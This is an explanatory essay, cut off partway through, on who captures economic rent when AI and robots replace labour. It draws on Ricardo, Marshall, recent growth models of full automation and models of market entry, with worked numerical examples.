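# Who earns the economic rents when AI removes labor from production

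## What economic rent is and how it differs from profit

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, puts capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40 percent, which leaves 60 to 80 percent for work. If AI and robots took over all of that work, the money firms now spend on wages could go to three groups. Customers would get it if competition from rivals that also had no payroll forced firms to cut their prices. Shareholders would get it if firms could keep their prices up. Owners of chips, electricity or building sites would get it if demand from all these firms drove up the price of those inputs.

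Economic rent is income that an owner receives beyond what is needed to keep the asset or firm supplying what it supplies. A tenant's monthly payment is only partly rent in this sense. The part paid for the location is rent, because the location would exist anyway, while the rest is a return on the building, which somebody had to put up and has to maintain. Profit in a company's accounts is a similar mixture. Some of it is the return investors require to keep their money in the business, and the rest is economic rent.

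### Where rents come from

The classic example of economic rent is farmland. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (first published in 1817), Ricardo used "rent" only for payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil", excluding whatever a tenant pays for drains, fences and barns. He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same labor and equipment. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays for it. Once a growing population forces farmers onto the 90-quarter land, which is free, the owner of the best land can charge ten quarters, because a farmer who pays that still keeps 90. When the 80-quarter land comes into use, the best land earns twenty quarters and the middle grade ten, while the worst land in use still earns nothing.

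The high price of corn causes the rent here, rather than the reverse. Ricardo argued that corn would cost just as much if every landlord waived the rent, because its price has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use. Waiving the rent would only let some farmers "live like gentlemen". The landlords have no market power, since there may be thousands of them competing for tenants. They earn scarcity rent, which is rent on something whose supply nobody can expand.

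Ricardo also saw why machines seldom earn economic rent. If each year's new machines were worse than the old ones, owners of the old machines would collect a rent like a landlord's. AI chips improve from one generation to the next, so an old chip earns a scarcity rent only while buyers cannot get enough of the new ones.

How long the scarcity lasts therefore matters a great deal. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) illustrates this with an imaginary shower of a few thousand meteoric stones, harder than diamonds and useful in many industries. If no more stones exist and they never wear out, their owners earn a pure rent. Its size depends on demand and the number of stones, and is limited only by the cost of steel tools in jobs where steel would do as well. In the second case, more stones are scattered over public ground, where a laborious search occasionally turns one up. People search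 until a find just repays the effort, so in the long run the value of a stone settles at the cost of finding one. In the third case, the stones are brittle and an inexhaustible store of them lies close at hand. Their owners then earn little more than ordinary interest on the cost of getting them.

Most equipment lies between these extremes, and Marshall called its earnings quasi-rent, a temporary return on an existing asset, which disappears once people build more of it. A data center that opens during a shortage earns a quasi-rent until its competitors open theirs. Marshall wrote in *On Rent* (1893) that land differs "in degree rather than in kind" from anything else whose supply is fixed for the period under discussion. He used a tax to illustrate this difference in degree. A tax on the irreplaceable stones falls wholly on their owners, who have no better option than to keep renting them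 out. But a tax on the brittle ones soon falls on the users, because otherwise nobody would fetch new stones.

Monopoly rent, by contrast, arises when somebody keeps rivals out or when there are too few rivals to force the price down. Marshall noted that a single authority owning all the stones would charge the same as many competing owners if it used every stone fully. It starts to earn monopoly rent when it leaves stones idle to raise the price. A dominant AI supplier could collect such a rent by charging for each use or for access. In a model in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), capping either charge shifts the rent to the other.

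Inventors also earn a rent until others imitate their invention. Economists often call this Schumpeterian rent, after Joseph Schumpeter. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, count only the payoff above the cost of innovating as rent. If only a few people have the skills to innovate, they can expect to earn such a rent, but if many equally able people can try, more of them join in until the expected rent is zero. A few will still win enormous amounts, but on average everyone else's losses offset those gains, so looking only at the winners overstates the rent.

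### Margins, returns and free entry

Gross margin, the figure people most often quote as evidence of rent, is revenue minus the direct cost of the goods sold, as a share of revenue. It excludes most research, overhead and financing costs, which can be most of an AI company's costs. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model that sells for one year, until a better one replaces it. Customers pay $1.5 billion, and the computing that serves them costs $0.4 billion, so the gross margin is 73 percent. Subtracting the training cost leaves $0.1 billion. If investors require a return of 10 percent a year on their $1 billion, the whole $0.1 billion goes to meeting that requirement, and the rent is zero.

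The training run in this example is a sunk cost, which the company cannot recover by leaving the market. Once the model exists, the company does better to keep selling at any price that covers the cost of running it, even if that price is too low for anyone to train the next model. Marshall described the same behavior in Victorian industry, where firms could run fixed plant for a year or more without earning a return on it before they gave up.

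A business with a low margin can still earn rent. A reseller of computing time with $10 billion of revenue and $9.5 billion of direct costs has a gross margin of 5 percent. If it has overheads of $0.2 billion and uses only $1 billion of capital, its operating profit is $0.3 billion, a 30 percent return on capital. With the same required return of 10 percent, two thirds of that profit is rent.

Return on capital (operating profit divided by the money invested) is therefore the better measure, and it should be compared with the cost of capital, the return that investors require. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, suggests 3 to 5 percent a year as the reward for waiting; investors will want something more for risk. The owner of a machine must first recover the value it loses, and Albrecht points out that a chip loses value as better chips arrive as well as through wear. This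 makes the measure less reliable, because a company that spreads the cost of its chips over six years, when they are worth little after three, will for a while report part of the cost of replacing them as profit.

Marshall describes two more ways that a firm's returns can mislead about rent. A firm may earn 50 percent on its capital in one year and need all of it to make up for lean years before and after. And a manufacturer who buys one of the irreplaceable stones at its market price can expect only ordinary interest on the outlay, because the price already reflects what the stone is likely to earn. The rent has gone to whoever owned the stone before its price rose.

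If anything removes rent, it is the entry of new firms. Under free entry, firms keep joining a market until expected profit, after all costs, is zero. Those costs include the cost of capital, so a business making zero profit in this sense still has healthy accounts and satisfied investors, but outsiders have no reason to enter the market. If returns are higher, someone builds another plant or trains another model, and the price drops.

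Entry is easier at some stages of AI production than at others. In *The geography of AI firms*, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) sort 1,246 companies in 32 economies into five layers: compute, cloud and related infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. In the keynote speech in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, starts lower down, with "land, power, and shell" (the building). Combining the two lists gives the layers that matter for rent: chips; power and sites; the cloud companies that rent out computing; models; and applications and distribution, through which AI reaches its users. The cloud layer contains a few very large companies, called hyperscalers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), and smaller neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI chips. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run them.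 *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes the largest firms, particularly American and Chinese ones, spreading across several layers, which makes it harder to tell from their accounts where a profit arose.

### A worked example

Suppose demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the quantity. At a price of 100, customers buy nothing, and each price cut of 1 sells one more unit. Production needs no labor and costs nothing per unit, but it needs capacity, and forty owners each have capacity for one unit. All of them sell, since any price above zero is better than standing idle. At any price below 60, customers want more than forty units and bid the price up, so it settles at 60 and the owners together earn 40 × 60 = 2,400. None of them has market power, because an owner who withdrew would give up 60 to raise the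 price by 1 for the other thirty-nine.

Customers gain too, because most would have paid more than 60. Their gains add up to 800. The table shows what happens as capacity grows, and its last column shows what one owner of all the capacity would earn.

| Capacity | Price, many owners | Owners' income | Customers' gain | Income of a single owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 800 | 2,400 |
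| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 2,500 |

With 100 units or more, customers get all the gain. The owners' combined income peaks at 2,500 with 50 units, so as a group they would prefer to stop there. But each owner still does better by adding a unit, because the others bear most of the fall in price. Trammell gives the example of a desert where oasis owners keep digging new wells until it becomes a swamp. Their combined income collapses, and the people who use the water benefit.

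At 40 units, a monopolist earns the same total as the forty competitors, so a price far above running cost does not prove monopoly. At 80 units, a single owner would leave 30 idle and sell 50 at a price of 50, earning 2,500 instead of the 1,600 that competing owners would earn together. The extra 900 is monopoly rent, and the customers' gain falls from 3,200 to 1,250.

Suppose now that capacity, which has been free so far, costs 20 per unit a year, including obsolescence and investors' required return. Under free entry, builders add capacity until the price falls to 20, at 80 units. Owners then earn 1,600, which only covers their costs, so none of it is rent. At 40 units, owners earn 2,400, of which 800 covers costs and 1,600 is rent. This is a quasi-rent if builders can eventually add forty more units, and a scarcity rent if a lack of land or grid connections permanently stops them. The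 price reaches zero at 100 units, but nobody would knowingly build that many at this cost. It would happen only if builders overshoot or if capacity, too, becomes free.

A fixed number of machines does not guarantee a rent either. If better software raises the output of each of the forty machines to 2.5 units, capacity rises to 100 and the owners' income falls from 2,400 to zero, even though no one has built another machine. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) derives a general version of this result. With demand for the automated good fixed, the rent on a fixed stock of compute shrinks towards zero as productivity rises, but it can persist where a ceiling on total output still binds. In the paper's simulations, which use synthetic numbers, compute rent fell from 64.28 to almost zero with the fixed stock and rose from 445.50 to 606.53 under the binding ceiling. The rent therefore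 depends heavily on demand, which may exceed 100 units if cheap AI creates enough new uses for itself.

### Two rival answers

One answer to the opening question is that competition passes the gains to customers. The CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, argues that in competitive markets savings "show up as lower prices and better service", as with every earlier general-purpose technology. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but it follows if new firms can enter the market freely, and the market for AI models offers some support. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that quality-adjusted prices of language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, while the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. But Korinek and Stiglitz observe that lower prices mostly benefit people who have money to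 spend, and people who used to live on wages may have little.

The other answer is that owners of scarce things keep the gains. Korinek (2024) argues in *The Economics of Transformative AI* that land was the bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution and labor has been the bottleneck since, which is why wages rose so much. Once machines can replace labor, the things that nobody can reproduce become relatively more valuable: land, raw materials and perhaps energy. Growth models with a fixed factor formalize this. Korinek counts compute and robots among the things that investment can multiply. If that is right, today's high earnings on chips are quasi-rents. If a few companies keep control of chips or of access to customers, they would also earn monopoly rents.

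Some of the public argument is about capital's share of income rather than rent. Trammell expects that share to approach 100 percent under full automation. Albrecht replies that returns fall as capital accumulates, so the share may rise a long way and then stop. Neither outcome requires any rent. If robots did all the work and their owners earned exactly the cost of capital, both wages and rent would be zero. A falling labor share is therefore poor evidence that anyone is earning rent.

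Falling prices are weak evidence for the competition answer, since costs may have fallen faster. Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition* (2026) reports an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which found that prices have risen more slowly in industries with high exposure to AI. This is relevant evidence, but the gap opened around 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so generative AI can hardly explain how it began. We also can't infer what happened to margins or returns from slower price growth alone. Better evidence would be prices that fall with costs while new firms enter and returns on capital fall towards the cost of capital.

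Evidence for the scarcity answer would be a return that stays above the cost of capital after rivals have had time to build, or a lasting rise in the price of land, power or grid connections while the output made with them gets cheaper. Idle capacity alongside a high price would suggest monopoly in particular. A few years of high returns would not be enough evidence, because a quasi-rent looks the same while it lasts. Rivals need perhaps a year or two to build a data center, and longer to build a chip factory or a high-voltage line. Both answers can also be true at once in different layers. Fierce competition among model companies may leave them with no rent while much of what their customers pay still goes to the owners of the chips and the electricity.

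## Growth models: who is paid once labor is not needed

A growth model is a small set of equations that describe how a whole economy turns inputs into output and how those inputs accumulate. In most growth models of full automation, labor's share of income falls towards zero. The models differ in who gets the income instead, mostly because economists make different assumptions about which inputs people can build more of.

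### Compute as a substitute for people

The simplest derivation is in *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025). Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with compute. Some work might take a lot of compute, so firms won't necessarily automate everything they can.

Suppose it takes five units of compute to replace one worker in some job. A person who does that job frees five units for other uses, so to the economy this person is worth the same as five extra units of compute. The same reasoning applies to every other job, with a different number, and people do best in whichever job within their skills saves the most compute. Adding up what everyone saves gives H, the compute needed to replace all human work. With Q units of compute in its data centers, the economy in effect has a single pool of Q + H. If doubling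 every input doubles output, output Y is proportional to the pool:

Y = A(Q + H)

In this equation, A is the output from one more unit of compute. Before AGI, production required both people and machines, so more machines made each worker more valuable. The equation instead adds their contributions together, so more machines do not make workers more valuable.

In a competitive market, each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output. Compute therefore earns AQ in total, workers earn AH, and labor's share is H/(Q + H). If A and H are both 1, raising Q from 1 to 99 raises output from 2 to 100 and lowers workers' share from half to 1 percent, but their wage stays the same.

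The equation needs a small addition if some work is inessential, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality and crafts as examples. Firms may never automate such work, but workers' pay can't rise above the cost of the compute that could replace them, because firms would then automate the job. Wages grow in a version where compute also does scientific research, since better technology makes the whole pool more productive, but labor's share of income still goes to zero.

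Restrepo compares brains and computers by operations per second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸, and a 2023 estimate for all the world's computers is about 10²¹. Even with the lowest figure for the brain, compute would have to grow roughly ten-thousandfold from its 2023 level to match eight billion people, at which point labor's share would fall to half. One estimate of the long-run limit on compute is 10⁵⁴, which leaves room for that growth. But AI may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain does for the same job, so these figures are a poor guide to when labor's share would fall that far.

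Restrepo's model doesn't show how much of compute's income is rent, because it takes the growth of Q as given and includes no cost of building data centers. At Q = 99, the owners of compute receive 99 and labor gets 1 percent, whatever those costs are. If chips, electricity and investors' required return come to 0.9 a year per unit of compute, about 89 of the owners' income covers costs and 10 is rent. If they come to 0.3, about 30 covers costs and 69 is rent.

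Entry also works differently here than in a single market, where new capacity pushes the price down. Once AGI does all the essential work, an extra unit of compute adds A however many units there are. If a unit costs less than A, people keep building until the cost rises to A. Interest rates may rise as builders compete for savings, or the price of something every builder needs, such as land or a mineral, may rise. In the second case, the rent goes to whoever owns the land or the mineral.

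Compute can earn more than A while automation is still under way. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, the value of each unit starts high and falls to A as more comes online, as a quasi-rent does. If a lack of know-how holds automation back, some workers earn the temporary premium instead. People with a skill that no AI system can yet replicate may be paid very well until AI can do the last of their tasks, when their wage drops to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

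Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and add more to output than they do outside. The proof fails if the old way also needs land or energy, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. In that case, the sum of wages and payments to the owners of land and other scarce inputs still can't fall below its pre-AGI level, but the landowners may get nearly all of it.

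### A factor nobody can reproduce

Korinek and Stiglitz studied that case in 2017. In their model, human and machine labor are perfect substitutes, and both work with some other input. The owner of an extra machine earns what it adds to output. But the machine also makes labor less scarce relative to the other input, so labor loses income and that input's owners gain exactly the same amount.

If the other input is ordinary capital, such as factories, people build more of it. In the simplest version, the wage eventually returns to its original level, while labor's share of income goes to zero. If the other input is land, people can't make more of it, so real wages fall and, in their words, the owners of non-reproducible factors "absorb all the rents".

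Suppose output is the square root of the product of land and work, so that land and work each receive half of output. There are 100 units of land and 100 workers, and each machine does the work of one person. Firms add machines until the last one adds just enough output to cover its yearly cost, including the return investors require.

| Yearly cost of a machine | People and machines | Output | Human wages | Machine owners | Landowners |
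|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines yet | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 200 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 495 | 500 |

In the last row, the machine owners receive almost half of output, but none of it is rent because it only covers their costs. Landowners receive ten times as much as at the start, though they have done nothing. Wages have fallen by 90 percent, but wages and land income together have risen from 100 to 505, as Restrepo's argument requires. If the 100 units had been factories instead of land, people would have built more of them. With 400 units of factories and 400 of work, output is 400 and the workers earn 50, the same as at the start but only an eighth of the total.

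Land's share of output stays at half in every row only because the formula fixes it there. If land is harder to replace than the formula assumes, its share grows, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect inventors to look for ways to use less of it. They also point out that scarce land can hurt workers even when production doesn't use it, because people need somewhere to live. Rich owners may take the best locations near a city's center, leaving workers with cheaper housing and longer commutes. A tax on land rent works like Marshall's tax on the irreplaceable stones, so in principle a government could use it to compensate workers without reducing output.

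Land and minerals also matter in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which simulates the path to full automation as well as the end state. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. In a scenario with full automation after five years, wages collapse after about three. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever.

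This hopeful case does not hold if production also needs a scarce input. Korinek and Suh rerun a scenario in which a constant fraction of tasks is automated every period, so that some human tasks always remain, but they add a fixed supply of minerals that receives 10 percent of output. Wages now peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than capital. Because minerals are limited, each extra machine adds less than the last, so people stop accumulating machines while automation continues to push workers into fewer tasks.

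Korinek and Suh set the mineral owners' share of output at 10 percent. Most of the rest goes to capital in the long run, but people accumulate capital only until its return just covers depreciation and compensates savers for waiting, which leaves no rent. The labor share can therefore be tiny and the capital share enormous while rent is only a tenth of output. The size of the rent depends on how much production relies on things in fixed supply, which can't be learned from the model.

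Korinek and Suh treat chips and chip factories as reproducible, though perhaps not some of the raw materials, but they allow compute to be scarce for a while. If AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks before the compute to run it exists, each new unit of compute at first replaces people in those tasks, and wages fall. Once people have left the tasks entirely, wages recover and the return on compute drops steeply to the return on other capital. The high returns are therefore temporary (a quasi-rent), although Korinek and Suh warn that the adjustment may take a long time.

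Other modelers assume a rent rather than derive it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates the competitive return on robots, which anyone can build, from a rent on the intellectual property in AI. It sets the rent at about an eighth of output, paid to foreign owners as a license fee. If the rent instead grows with automation, it reaches a quarter of output, or nearly half in the extreme case, and foreigners end up owning almost all of the capital stock instead of about 70 percent. This result matters a great deal to a country that imports its AI, but it follows from an assumption about the pricing power of AI sellers, which a growth model can't test.

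### When cheap goods raise rents and when they don't

Cheaper machines enrich landowners in the land example, but they do not always do so in Song's September 2026 model, where the result depends on what people do with the money they save.

The economy in this model has a fixed total M of some general resource. People can consume the resource directly, or producers can turn it into an automated good, which they sell at cost. There is also a good in fixed supply, such as land in a popular location. Song assumes people's tastes lead them to spend b on the fixed good for every g they spend on consuming the resource directly, whatever the prices are.

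The rent follows in two steps. Spending on the fixed good, all of which is rent to its owners, equals b/g times direct consumption. And direct consumption equals M minus the resource that producers use up, which is the same as spending on the automated good because they sell at cost. Therefore:

rent on the fixed good = (b/g)(M − spending on automated goods)

Suppose M is 100 and b equals g. If people buy 60 units of the automated good at a cost of 1 each, they spend 60 and the rent is 40. If the cost then falls to 0.25 and people buy 80 units, they spend only 20 and the rent doubles to 80. If they instead buy 320 units at the lower cost, they spend 80 and the rent falls to 20. The rent rises if quantity grows by a smaller factor than cost falls, and it falls if quantity grows by a larger one.

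Under Song's assumptions, with identical people, whether automation raises or lowers the rent on the fixed good depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. The rent rises if the value of one more unit of the automated good falls by more than half whenever its quantity doubles, and falls if that value drops by less than half. Song checked this in simulations of made-up economies, which can only confirm the algebra. The fixed good's price, which could not exceed 10, rose by 7.1 when people tired of the automated good quickly and fell by 3.7 when they tired of it slowly.

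In a June 2026 podcast, Patel cited work by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. In Song's terms, that would leave more money to bid for things in fixed supply. AI might reverse that decline if people keep finding new uses for compute.

Falling spending also explains why a fixed stock of compute can lose its rent in Song's model. Compute is one of several inputs, and its owners always receive 35 percent of what customers pay for the automated good. Demand is fixed at 100 units, so when productivity doubles, producers need much less of the other inputs. The price falls, customers spend less in total, and the compute owners' 35 percent share is worth less. With these figures, each doubling of productivity cuts the rent by about two thirds.

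A binding capacity limit has the opposite effect, because better technology can't get around it. Suppose only 40 units of a service can reach customers, and the last buyer is willing to pay 60. If each unit costs 20 to produce, the owners of the capacity earn 40 on each, or 1,600 in total. If the cost falls to 5, the price stays at 60 because there are still only 40 units, so the owners keep the whole saving and earn 2,200.

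It is unclear which description fits a real shortage. A grid connection limits a data center's megawatts, but more efficient software produces more answers per megawatt, so a shortage of power may behave like the fixed stock of chips. It behaves like the capacity limit only if demand keeps up with the gains in efficiency. The fixed stock would also keep its rent if demand grew fast enough, because 35 percent of undiminished spending would still be a large sum.

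One limit of Song's equation is that the total resource never grows, so the rent in the example can't exceed 100 even if automated goods become free. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, landowners gain without limit as machines get cheaper. Song's equation also assumes that builders can't add to the fixed good when its rent is high, and that competition holds the price of the automated good at cost.

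Who uses the fixed good then depends on who owns it. With b equal to g, each person's share of its use is the average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of ownership. Someone with 10 percent of the other purchasing power and half the land would use 30 percent of the land. Someone whose only asset was labor that nobody needs would have neither purchasing power nor land, so they would use none of it.

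### Whether people will still pay for people

Labor may keep some income if a few tasks still need people and machines make people far more productive in them. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labor income near full automation depends on whether the number of tasks that need people falls faster than AI raises the value of human work in each remaining task. If the number of tasks halves while the value of work in each one doubles, labor income stays the same.

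A more basic objection is that some goods are valuable partly because a person makes them. A machine may play the same notes, but people may still prefer a human concert. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows that even a mild preference of this kind could be enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L the quantity of human-made ones, and e about 2.72. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1, and people could live well without the latter. But robots can multiply, while each person can supply only so much human work.

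Prices in a competitive market are proportional to what one more unit is worth to buyers. If L stays at 1 and there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, people spend about 9 percent of their income on human work. At five units they spend 52 percent, and at ten units 99 percent, because by then another machine-made good is worth almost nothing to them. This is Song's mechanism with people in place of land, and the performers' pay would be largely a scarcity rent.

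Trammell thinks standard growth models tend to miss this possibility because they combine everything into a single good, output. In such a model, labor can keep its share only if it is needed to produce machines as well as concerts. These models also usually assume that rich and poor people divide their budgets in the same way, so no good can be a luxury.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about human work. Imas expects spending and jobs to move into a "relational sector", where the human involved is part of what the customer is buying. A doctor's job might belong to this sector if AI did all the paperwork and diagnosis but patients paid extra for a person to explain the result and support them. MIT FutureTech's copy of the essay also gives the example of a coffee chain that is hiring more baristas per store and rolling back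 automation.

There is some experimental evidence for the preference. In the conversation with Patel, Imas described a study in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the price of the AI print didn't change. People may therefore be paying partly for a connection with one particular artist, which would be hard to supply on a large scale. An art print is also a small purchase in today's economy, and Imas says nobody has the data on consumer demand needed for a forecast.

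Societies could also reserve jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of them, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. But if a government held back automation in general to maximize wage growth, the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of its potential output. Trammell expects such restrictions to be temporary, because countries that let AI do more would probably outcompete the rest.

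Trammell doesn't expect his satisfaction formula to describe the long run. Natural beaches, minerals, historical artifacts and patented products will also stay scarce, and they could absorb the money just as easily as human work. In the United States, mining (1.2 percent of GDP) is already slightly larger than arts, entertainment and recreation (1.1 percent). People may also never tire of goods that help them beat someone else, such as weapons, lawyers and advertising, since each side wants more when the other side has more.

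Human services also take up the customer's time, so they become less attractive as the alternatives improve. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver, even for free. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, someone might enjoy an evening of it more than an evening at a human concert, even a free one. The performers would then earn nothing from that customer, however scarce they were.

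The reply I find hardest to dismiss concerns goods that don't exist yet.

If AI can invent new products as well as make existing ones, machine-made goods as a group may never become so plentiful that people stop wanting more. Trammell suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. But people then invented cars and smartphones, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales likewise fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth, as competitors introduced new drinks. Imas accepts this logic and thinks the big open question is how quickly new uses for compute will appear.

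Savers could have the same effect. People who want capital for its own sake, or to explore space, save more than people who mainly want concerts. Over time they come to own most of the wealth, and the economy's spending increasingly reflects their tastes. Imas answers that if most people had enough of what capital produces, returns on capital would fall, giving the rich less reason to save and more reason to spend on human services. The savers Trammell describes would keep accumulating capital even if returns fell.

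Even if Trammell is right that labor's share goes to zero, the income need not become rent. Inventing new goods takes research, and he expects research by machines to absorb a growing share of income as ideas get harder to find. The profits on new goods would then largely cover the cost of that research.

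## Models of competition: when entry removes a margin

Most growth models either assume that competition keeps prices down to costs or assume a rent without explaining it. Models of a single industry can explain where the rent comes from because they determine how many firms a market can support and what those firms charge. The example here again uses the demand curve P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs nothing to produce. This time any firm can serve any number of customers, but it must first pay a fixed cost, such as the cost of training an AI model.

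### How many firms a market has room for

Suppose two firms sell identical products and customers buy the cheaper one. If one firm charges 50, the other can charge 49 and take every customer, so they undercut each other until the price is zero. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Customers get the whole gain of 5,000, but if each firm spent 400 to enter, each loses that amount.

A firm that foresees this won't enter. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, proves that any sunk cost, however small, keeps the second firm out if competition after entry would be this fierce. Here, a sunk cost of 4 would deter entry as well as one of 400. The first firm then charges the monopoly price of 50 and earns 2,500, or 2,100 after its fixed cost.

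If both firms must decide at the same time, there is also an equilibrium in which each enters with a probability of 84 percent. An entrant then has a 16 percent chance of being alone and earning 2,500, so its expected earnings equal the 400 it spends to enter. About 70 percent of the time, both firms enter and each loses its 400. About a quarter of the time, only one enters and it looks extremely profitable, although its expected rent was zero.

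One odd consequence is that a legal minimum price can make things cheaper. If the minimum is 9, two firms that share the market take in about 410 each, which covers their costs, so both enter and the price falls from 50 to 9. Stiglitz doesn't recommend such a law in general, partly because a government would struggle to find the right minimum.

Price wars are milder when firms must build capacity first. Kreps and Scheinkman showed that firms which choose their capacity and then compete on price can reach the same outcome as firms that choose only quantities, which economists call Cournot competition. Each firm stops expanding when the revenue from one more unit no longer makes up for the lower price on its other units. If demand is 100 minus the price and costs are zero, n identical firms each sell 100/(n + 1) units, and the price is also 100/(n + 1).

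| Firms | Price | Income per firm | After a fixed cost of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 711 |
| 3 | 25 | 625 | 225 |
| 4 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 278 | −122 |

Four firms enter and a fifth stays out. All four have a gross margin of 100 percent because they have no direct costs, but none earns any rent. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) applies the same condition to AI suppliers, which train a model only if the margin on each use, multiplied by expected lifetime use, covers the cost of training. Here the product is 20 × 20 = 400.

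Suppose each unit used to require 40 in labor costs. The market could then support only two firms, which charged 60. When automation removes the labor cost, those two firms cut their price to 33.3 and earn 711 each beyond their fixed cost. This profit is a quasi-rent because it lasts only until two more firms enter and the price falls to 20. Customers then receive the whole saving of 40 per unit. The gross margin has risen from a third to 100 percent, but rent is zero after entry, as it was before automation. A monopolist protected from entry by a sunk cost would have cut its price only from 70 to 50 and kept half of the saving.

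Free entry can still leave some rent, because firms come in whole numbers. If the fixed cost is 300, a fifth firm would lose money, so the four incumbents keep 100 each. If the fixed cost is 1,200, even a second firm would lose money, so the only firm in the market keeps 1,300. This remaining rent matters most when fixed costs are large relative to the market, as they may be for the most advanced AI models.

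Even with free entry, a firm also earns a rent if it has an advantage that others can't copy. If one company can train an equally good model for 300 while its rivals need 400, it earns a rent of 100, for the same reason that the owner of better land earns a rent in Ricardo's theory. The handbook chapter *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019) defends the usual assumption that firms are identical by arguing that patents and private know-how tend to matter less in the long run.

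### Fixed costs that grow with the market

A larger market normally has room for more firms. If the number of customers doubles and the fixed cost stays at 400, there is room for six firms and the price falls to about 14. With a hundred times as many customers, there is room for 49 firms and the price falls to 2.

Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why this often doesn't happen. Firms choose some of their fixed costs, such as advertising and research, to make customers prefer their product. Sutton calls these endogenous sunk costs. Developing a better product costs the same however many people buy it, so a larger market justifies spending more. If the market doubles and every firm doubles its fixed spending to 800 to keep up, there is still room for only four firms and the price is still 20, as it would be if both grew a hundredfold.

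Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. In markets such as salt and sugar, where advertising has little effect, concentration could fall very low as the market grew. In heavily advertised markets, it stayed above a floor however large the market became. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though food brands are very different from AI models.

Customers may benefit from the escalation. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, simulated Sutton's model and found that once the market passed a certain size, the number of firms slowly fell and the price rose, but quality rose faster, so customers got more quality per dollar. The four firms in the example above don't gain, since they still earn no rent. Their extra revenue goes to those who supply the inputs that improve quality. For an AI company, these inputs are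 chips, electricity and researchers' work, and their suppliers may be earning rents even if the company isn't.

Training costs look like endogenous sunk costs, since developers decide how much to spend. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and a finding that such spending had grown about threefold a year. If that trend continued, training a single model would cost roughly $350 billion in 2030. In one scenario in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), the cost rises from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. The projections for 2030 differ roughly tenfold or more, which is a good reason not to rely on either.

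The escalation lasts only while enough customers will pay for something better. In the same scenario, most customers settle for open models, which cost about a thousandth as much to develop, while the leading closed models become luxury products. If only a quarter of the customers in the example wanted the luxury version, one firm could earn 625 from them, and a second firm couldn't cover its cost of 400. The luxury market would be a monopoly with a rent of 225, unless the cheap models were good enough to hold its price down.

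Removing labor costs doesn't weaken Sutton's argument. A developer that no longer has to pay researchers can spend the savings on more compute, and probably has to if its rivals do.

### When the threat of entry is enough

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, argued that even a monopolist may be unable to earn a rent. He calls a market contestable if a newcomer can produce as cheaply and as well as the incumbent and can recover all its entry costs when it leaves. Any profit then attracts "hit-and-run" entry, in which a newcomer undercuts the incumbent, collects the profit, and leaves before prices change.

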